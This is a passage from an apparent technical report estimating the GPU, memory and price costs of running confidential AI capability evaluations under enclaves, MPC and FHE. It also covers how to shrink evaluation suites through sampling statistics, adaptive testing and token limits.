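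The amount of attention computation depends on the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the length of the text, but not on the number of experts. Doubling both the layers and the heads would make PermLLM send about four times as much attention data, whether the model had eight experts or 128. Under MPC and FHE, attention accounts for most of the cost of the long agent transcripts, so multiplying the upper estimates for those tasks by 131 would be wrong.

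#### Memory

Encoded weights did grow roughly in line with parameters, by a factor of 59. Storage may therefore stop a large run before computing time does. The estimates for Mistral Large 4 are:

| Technique | Space for the weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | 610 GB | published file size at four bits per weight |
| MPC | 8.4 TB on each server | scaled, eight bytes per share |
| FHE | about 129 TB | scaled from Llama-3-8B's 982 GB |

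Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives the enclave figure and reports that the compressed model requires four B200 or B300 GPUs. Under MPC, one server's shares alone would fill the memory of 105 H100s or 46 B200s. Under FHE, the weights would fill the main memory of more than 60 servers like those Jayashankar and colleagues used, which had at most 2 TB each.

The FHE software also has to move the weights to the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 GB per second from the processor's memory to one B200 without enclave protection. At that rate, moving 129 TB takes about 42 minutes. With one GPU and one token at a time, the transfer alone would take 26 times as long as the whole computation for an 8-billion-parameter model. Spreading the weights over many GPUs would shorten the transfer, and using each transfer for several answers would reduce the time per answer, but somebody would first have to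 build a system of that size.

### A measured enclave run at 229 billion parameters

The enclave estimate can start from a measurement on a much larger model. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 228.7 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. With protection on, eight B200s produced 5,717 output tokens per second while handling 128 requests at a time, each with 1,024 prompt tokens and 2,048 output tokens. At that speed, the 40 million output tokens of the long answers would take 1.9 hours, or 16 GPU-hours. Four B200s handling 32 requests at a time produced about 2,420 tokens per second, so the same output would take 18 GPU-hours.

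MiniMax-M2.7 took about 10 times as much B200 time per token as Qwen3-8B under protection, and about 15 times as much without protection. (The two tests used different software and batch sizes.) Parameter counts would have given poor estimates of these ratios. MiniMax-M2.7 has fewer active parameters than Qwen3-8B has in total, so scaling by active parameters gives slightly less time per token than Qwen3-8B, while scaling by total parameters gives 29 times as much.

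In an enclave, the total parameter count matters because of batching. Each token uses only a few experts, but different tokens use different ones. If 128 tokens each choose four of 128 experts at random, fewer than 2% of the experts go unused. The GPUs must therefore read almost all the weights at every step, even though the arithmetic per token stays small.

Mistral Large 4 has 4.6 times the total parameters of MiniMax-M2.7 and 8.7 times the active parameters. Scaling the 16 GPU-hours by these two factors gives about 70 to 135 B200-hours for the long answers. At an assumed $8 per B200-hour, twice the hourly price of an H100, they would cost about $600 to $1,100. Each answer would take roughly 7 to 13 minutes.

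For the agent tasks, the closest test used prompts of 32,768 tokens and answers of 2,048, and reached 1,159 tokens per second on eight GPUs. Scaling from that speed, the 100 million output tokens would take about 900 to 1,700 B200-hours and cost $7,000 to $13,000. Each attempt would take roughly four to seven hours, excluding time spent waiting for tools. The suite's transcripts average about six times the length of the test's prompts, which biases these estimates low. But they are also biased high, because the test processed 16 prompt tokens for every output token, while the agent tasks add only one prompt token per output token if the operator keeps the KV cache.

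#### A check against public prices

Mistral charges $0.70 per million new prompt tokens, $0.07 per million cached ones and $2.10 per million output tokens for ordinary access without an enclave. These rates give another estimate for the reference suite:

| Tokens | Amount | Price |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt tokens | 106.5 million | $75 |
| Cached prompt tokens, agent tasks | 19.9 billion | $1,390 |
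| Output tokens | 140 million | $290 |
| Total | | about $1,760 |

Rereading the agents' transcripts accounts for almost 80% of the bill, even though cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal prompt price. If the software didn't use the cache, those 19.9 billion tokens would cost about $13,900. Tom's Hardware reported a 50% discount at launch. If the prices above still include it, the full price of the suite would be about $3,500.

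Both totals are well below the $8,000 to $14,000 estimated from the MiniMax measurements for the long answers and agent tasks together. A company with many customers can fill its GPUs more evenly than an evaluator with one suite, and Mistral may be pricing close to cost. A realistic range for one protected run is therefore a few thousand dollars to about $14,000, excluding staff time.

#### Spreading the model over several GPUs

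The slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs depends on how the operator divides a large model's work among them. When Asad and Grunseid split the attention step of MiniMax-M2.7 between two GPUs, the throughput loss rose from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token ones. They also tested Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs, with each GPU handling the whole attention step for its own requests and only the experts spread across GPUs. In that test, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same prompt lengths. An evaluator with long agent transcripts should ask for the second arrangement.

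More GPUs can also make room for more attempts. Each B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so after loading Mistral Large 4, four of them have about 120 GB left and eight have about 850 GB. If the cache took as much space per token as Qwen3-8B's, four GPUs could hold about four agent transcripts of average length, and eight could hold about 29. Doubling the number of GPUs would make room for about seven times as many attempts at the agent tasks.

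Still larger models may not fit on one server. If Kimi K3 compresses as well as Mistral Large 4, it needs about 1.6 TB, more than eight B200s can hold. Its operator would have to connect two servers. NVIDIA's protected mode blocks the usual direct link between a GPU and the network, so the data has to pass through CPU memory on both servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows the model, so the low overheads above apply only to models that fit on one server.

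### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table varies the estimate for the long answers. Except in the last two rows, the model has about 8 billion parameters.

| Change | Enclave | MPC | FHE | Does the ranking change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 | $440,000 | $4.3 million | – |
| Answers twice as long | $40 | $880,000 | $8.6 million | no |
| 20 attempts per item instead of 10 | $24 | $880,000 | $8.6 million | no |
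| GPU price of $2 per hour | $6 | $240,000 | $2.2 million | no |
| MPC at 200 seconds per token | $12 | $30 million | $4.3 million | yes, FHE beats MPC |
| FHE at 5.4 minutes per token | $12 | $440,000 | $14 million | no |
| Mistral Large 4, active experts only | $600–1,100 | $2.9 million | $28 million | no |
| Mistral Large 4, all experts under MPC and FHE | $600–1,100 | $58 million | $570 million | no |

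Doubling the output length and doubling the number of attempts have nearly the same effect on the cost of MPC and FHE, but they affect the schedule differently. Additional attempts can run in parallel on extra machines, but an answer twice as long takes at least nine days under FHE instead of four and a half. An evaluator with one week could therefore double the attempts under FHE but not the length. In the enclave, doubling the length more than doubles the cost, because generating each new token requires reading a longer cache.

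GPU rental makes up most of the cost of all three techniques, so a change in the hourly price changes their costs by almost the same proportion. Halving the price saves an evaluator $2.1 million under FHE and $6 in an enclave, but doesn't change how the techniques rank by cost.

Seconds per token is the assumption most likely to change whether MPC or FHE is cheaper. An MPC session occupies three GPUs and an FHE computation occupies one, so they cost the same when MPC takes about a third as long per token. With FHE at 97 seconds per token, MPC is cheaper below about 32 seconds. PermLLM is far below that limit and PUMA is far above it. To match PermLLM's cost, FHE would have to take about 10 seconds per token, a tenfold improvement, but sharing bootstraps among eight answers might bring it only to 47 seconds.

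Expert routing would change whether FHE or MPC is cheaper only if it affected them differently. If FHE could run just the active experts while MPC had to run them all, FHE would cost $28 million and MPC $58 million. It is more likely that only MPC could run just the active experts, since the published work on hiding the choice of experts with secret weights uses MPC. FHE would then cost about 200 times as much as MPC, up from 10 times.

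For the short questions, whether MPC or FHE is cheaper depends mainly on the price of network traffic. FuseFSS sends so many keys that it costs less than FHE only if traffic is priced below a few hundredths of a cent per gigabyte and the keys arrive before the GPUs need them. Both conditions could hold if all the servers were in one building with free local traffic. PermLLM sends much less data. If it needs 20 MB for each prompt token too, sending the 30 TB for all 5,000 questions would cost $1,500. Its total cost would then be close to that of FHE, though nobody has timed it on prompts of this length.

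For this part, the GPU time costs less than a dollar in an enclave and $1,200 to $1,600 under FHE. The difference equals the cost of 12 to 16 hours of staff time at $100 per hour. If reviewing and approving the enclave's code took that much longer than preparing the FHE run, FHE would be cheaper overall. This seems unlikely at present, because preparing the FHE run involves replacing parts of the model with polynomials and checking the results. It could happen if a developer had already done that work for another evaluator.

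Such a reversal is not plausible for the long answers, because the enclave is cheaper than the lowest MPC estimate by the equivalent of about 4,400 hours of staff time, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Guarding the machine does not change this. The 150 hours of guard time for a run on eight GPUs would cost $15,000, which is more than six times the cost of the GPUs but only about 3% of the MPC bill for the long answers alone.

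## How to make the suite smaller or cheaper

An evaluator can reduce the cost of a suite by using fewer items, fewer attempts, shorter answers or a lower token limit. How much each cut saves depends on the secure computation technique. Dropping 4,500 of the 5,000 short questions in the reference suite would save about $120,000 under MPC and over $1,000 under FHE, but less than a dollar in an enclave, where nearly all the cost comes from the agent tasks.

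### What fewer items cost in certainty

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 50%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points with 5,000 questions and 2.2 points with 500. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so using a tenth of the questions widens it from ±1.4 points to ±4.4.

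Related questions give less certainty than this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups, such as several about the same laboratory protocol. In the extreme case, where the model gets either every question in a group right or every one wrong, 500 questions in 100 groups of five give only as much certainty as 100 unrelated ones, and the standard error is 5 points.

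Repeating a task can reduce the error in an average score less than adding a new task does. With five attempts at each of 100 agent tasks, the standard error for a 50% score is 2.2 points if every task has the same chance of success, but 5 points if the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt at each of the 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points in both cases. Five attempts at each of 20 tasks cost the same as that, but the standard error is between 5 and 11 points. An evaluator who wants an average score should therefore cut attempts per task before cutting tasks.

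Rare dangerous successes are a different problem, because a single one may matter. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*, so 300 failures in a row rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence. For small *n* the exact bound is lower than 3/*n* but still high, at 78% after two failures and 45% after five. A model that has failed a hacking task five times might therefore still succeed in almost half its attempts. If all 500 agent attempts in the reference suite failed, the bound would be 0.6%, but this applies only to the average over the 100 tasks, and the rate on one task could be much higher.

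When there are no successes, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the error bar is useless. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test saves questions by skipping those whose outcome the evaluator can already predict. It uses item response theory, a statistical model of exams. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

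*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The test then works like this:

1. Collect many earlier models' answers to every question, and estimate *a* and *b* for each question.
2. Assume that the new model has average ability, and give it a question of matching difficulty.
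3. Update the estimate of *θ* after each answer.
4. Choose the next question for its information, which is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) at the current estimate.
5. Stop when the standard error of *θ*, which is 1 ÷ √(total information), falls below a chosen limit.

If *a* is 1, a question that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units of information, and one with a 95% chance provides 0.0475. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 therefore takes 45 questions at the 50% level or about 234 at the 95% level.

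*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a system of this kind calibrated on more than 3,000 models. ATLAS allows for lucky guesses and picks at random among the five most informative questions. The table shows the average error in its estimates of three full-test scores, compared with the error from using 100 random questions converted to a score in the same way.

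| Test | 100 random questions | ATLAS, strict limit | ATLAS, loose limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 4.9 points | 4.8 points, 70 questions | 5.0 points, 32 questions |
| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | 2.1 points | 2.3 points, 48 questions | 2.3 points, 30 questions |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 2.4 points | 2.0 points, 41 questions | 2.1 points, 30 questions |

These are large savings compared with the full tests, which have up to thousands of questions, but most of the saving comes from accepting an error of a few points, and random sampling would achieve that part too. At a similar error, adaptive selection needs 30–70% fewer questions than random sampling. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports a similar pattern for rankings. Its adaptive method reduced the average error in rank by 9.9 places compared with random selection when each test had 10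 questions, but by only 0.8 places when each had 500.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks, including the biology part of WMDP. Adaptive testing cut the number of questions by at least 80% on every benchmark where the shorter test could closely reproduce the full ranking of models. This reduction is less useful for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a ranking doesn't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

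Adaptive testing also requires asking the questions one after another. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening tests, lists the extra waiting time as one of the main drawbacks of adaptive testing. Under FHE, 50 short questions in a row would take about four hours, which is acceptable, but 50 long answers at 4.5 days each would take 225 days. In an enclave the time is not a problem, but the program that chooses the questions has to be part of the software that both sides approve.

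### Why earlier models' results can mislead

Choosing questions by earlier results works worst when a model may be stronger than any before it, which is also when developers most need these evaluations. Suppose earlier models always solve 30 of 100 tasks, sometimes solve 40 and never solve the other 30. An evaluator who keeps only the middle 40 will give 100% both to a new model that solves all except the 30 that earlier models never solved and to one that solves all 100. Spagliardi and colleagues' fixed subsets leave out questions that nearly all earlier models answered the same way, so they would leave out any question that none of those models could answer.

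Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured the effect with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. They split the models into earlier and new ones first at random, then with the weakest half as the earlier models and the top 30% as the new ones. The table gives the average error in points.

| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger |
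|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Best learned method for similar models, 50 questions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| AIPW, 50 questions | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of 100 random questions | 3.3 | 3.1 |

More questions hardly helped the learned method, which was still off by 11.1 points with 200. (The paper also says that a random sample of twice the size beats every method when the models are similar, but the averages in the table don't support this.)

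Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) held up better because it starts from a random sample. It uses earlier models' results to predict the new model's result on every question, then corrects the average prediction by the error on the sample. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found the same with newer methods. For stronger models, a plain random sample beat every method except AIPW.

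ATLAS lost less accuracy on newer models. After it was calibrated on models released before May 2024, its average error on a science test rose from 3.2 points to 4.4 for later models. But this was an easier trial, because the later models were not selected for being stronger.

Another difficulty with a private suite is that few models have answered its questions. The evaluator can run open-weight models on its own machines without revealing anything, but the developer's model may well be stronger than all of them. A random sample is therefore safer, with AIPW if enough earlier results exist.

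Scores on agent tasks can also depend on the software around the model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier attempts had solved. This removed 44–70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings, but predictions of actual scores became much worse when the agent software changed. Ndzomga recommends running the full set after a major jump in capability.

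### A single letter or a long answer

Scoring a multiple-choice question by its answer probabilities takes one pass over the prompt, while generating a long answer takes thousands more passes. Under FHE, one long answer from the reference suite costs about $430 in GPU time, as much as roughly 1,400 short questions. In an enclave, it costs a fraction of a cent, as much as about 24 short questions.

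Probabilities also contain more information than the chosen letter. A model that gives 45% to the right answer and 40% to a wrong one is much less certain than a model that gives the right answer 99%. Spagliardi and colleagues had to adapt two of their methods because these probabilities are often unavailable for closed models. Under FHE in its simplest form, the evaluator gets them anyway.

A model that answers with a single letter can't reason first. This probably matters little for a question about a known fact, but it could matter a lot for one that needs several steps of reasoning. Adding 2,000 tokens of reasoning to each short question would take about six GPU-hours in an enclave at long-text serving speeds, but 270,000 GPU-hours under FHE. An evaluator can estimate how much capability the single-letter format misses by running non-secret questions with and without reasoning through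 the developer's ordinary interface. A high score on short questions still doesn't replace testing long answers, because choosing the right protocol from four options is easier than writing one.

### What a low token limit hides

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with much larger token budgets than usual. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and any correct submission counted.

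| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

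The two gains of almost 12 points are rough averages. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received automated feedback on whether each submission was correct and 8.3 points when it did not. The small gains on software tasks don't justify a lower limit, because the usual budgets for those tasks are already large.

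Cyber tasks are more sensitive to the token limit. AISI estimates that with 80% reliability, the best models can do cyber tasks roughly 2 hours long at a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours long at 50 million. On its simulated networks, AISI measured gains of up to 59% when it raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues offer a simple check for whether the limit is too low:

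growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

If a score rises from 40% at 25 million tokens to 43% at 50 million, it is growing by 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The paper calls growth below 1 point weak. All ten models tested on its capture-the-flag tasks were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes another way to set the limit, proposed by the security firm Irregular. The evaluator picks the limit with the lowest cost per success, counting the cost of failed attempts. This figure is a good estimate of what an attack would cost, but the success rate may still be rising at that limit, so the evaluation can understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

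*What the cuts save in an enclave.* The next table applies different cuts to the reference suite, with an 18% overhead for the enclave.

| Change | GPU-hours | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 590 | – |
| 500 random short questions instead of 5,000 | 590 | standard error rises from 0.7 to 2.2 points |
| Two attempts per agent task instead of five | 240 | bound after only failures on a task rises from 45% to 78% |
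| 50 agent tasks instead of 100 | 300 | standard error rises to between 3.2 and 7.1 points |
| 100 turns per agent attempt instead of 200 | 150 | any success that comes after turn 100 |
| Summary of old turns at 130,000 tokens | 200 | details that the summary omits |

Halving the turns saves the most, about $1,800, because it also halves the average transcript length. But it reduces the tokens processed per attempt from 40 million to 10 million, and about 8% of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks needed more than 10 million, so it is a poor choice for an evaluator that wants to know whether a model is dangerous.

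The agent software can replace old turns with a summary written by the model, which saves almost as much without ending any attempt early. McFadyen and colleagues' software did this at 130,000 tokens. The estimate of 200 GPU-hours assumes summaries of 10,000 tokens.

*EarlyEval* (2026) proposes stopping an agent attempt early and predicting its outcome from the work so far. For dangerous capabilities, the predictor would have to recognise the rare attempts that succeed only near the end and may look like failures until then.

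### A mixed plan for the reference suite

The evaluator doesn't have to use one technique for everything. Suppose it considers 500 of the short questions too sensitive for an enclave. It could run those under FHE and everything else in the enclave:

| Arrangement | Enclave GPU-hours | FHE GPU-hours | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything under FHE | 0 | at least 3.8 million | at least $15 million |
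| Everything in an enclave | 590 | 0 | $2,400 |
| 500 short questions under FHE, the rest in an enclave | 590 | 31–39 | $2,500 |
| All 5,000 short questions under FHE, the rest in an enclave | 590 | 308–394 | $3,600–3,900 |

Encrypting the 500 questions adds about $120 to $160 in GPU time. The staff time to prepare a second system would cost far more, and once that system works, the evaluator may as well encrypt all 5,000. For a trillion-parameter model, the 500 questions might cost from $800 to $21,000, and the developer would have to store over 100 TB of encoded weights even for a few questions.

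The mixed plan protects less than running everything under FHE. If someone breaks the enclave, the long answers, the agent tasks and any short questions in it leak. The leaked items could also reveal the subject of an encrypted question, so the evaluator should keep items on the same topic together where it can. The developer loses protection too, because the weights would stay on its own machines under FHE alone, but the mixed plan also puts them in the enclave.

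The enclave's attestation doesn't cover the encrypted part, where the developer could run a weaker model. The evaluator can check for this by sending about 100 ordinary questions through both the enclave and the encrypted system. The developer can't tell which encrypted questions are the checks. If both systems run the same model, their answers should mostly agree, with small differences caused by the polynomial approximations. This check takes about eight GPU-hours.

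A more serious limitation is that the most sensitive questions get only single-letter answers. If some of them need long answers, the evaluator could run a few under encryption. Ten long answers would take about 1,080 GPU-hours, or 4.5 days on ten GPUs, and cost $4,300, more than the whole enclave run. If the model failed the same item all ten times, the upper bound on its success rate for that item would still be 26%.

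### Fitting a suite to a budget and a deadline

1. Decide what result would change the release decision, and work out how many attempts are needed to detect it or rule it out.
2. Estimate how long the longest attempt takes, including tools. If it misses the deadline, choose a faster technique for that part instead of shortening the attempt.
3. Set aside money for staff and failed runs, then price each part of the suite.
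4. Run a few non-secret tasks with a generous token limit, and see where the success rate stops rising.
5. If the total is still too high, summarise old agent turns first, then reduce attempts, and only then drop items. Lower the token limit last.
6. Choose the items at random within each topic and difficulty level, but keep all the longest tasks. AISI has only six cyber tasks of eight hours or more, so losing even a few would leave little evidence about long attacks.
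7. Fix the sample and the stopping rule before the real run. An evaluator that checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good needs a statistical rule designed for that, as Ling and colleagues point out.

Some results suggest that the evaluator has cut too far:

- The score is still rising by more than a point per tenfold increase in tokens, or many failed attempts ended because they ran out of tokens.
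- The error range includes the danger threshold. With 17 successes on 100 tasks, for example, the range is about 10% to 24%, which can't settle whether the model is above or below 20%.
- The model solves every item in the sample, so the score no longer shows how capable it is.
- Two random halves of the sample lead to different decisions.
- A task that the model solved once has too few attempts to show whether the success was luck. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only after two successes. A model with a 50% success rate has an 81% chance of meeting that standard in five attempts, but only a 25% chance in two.
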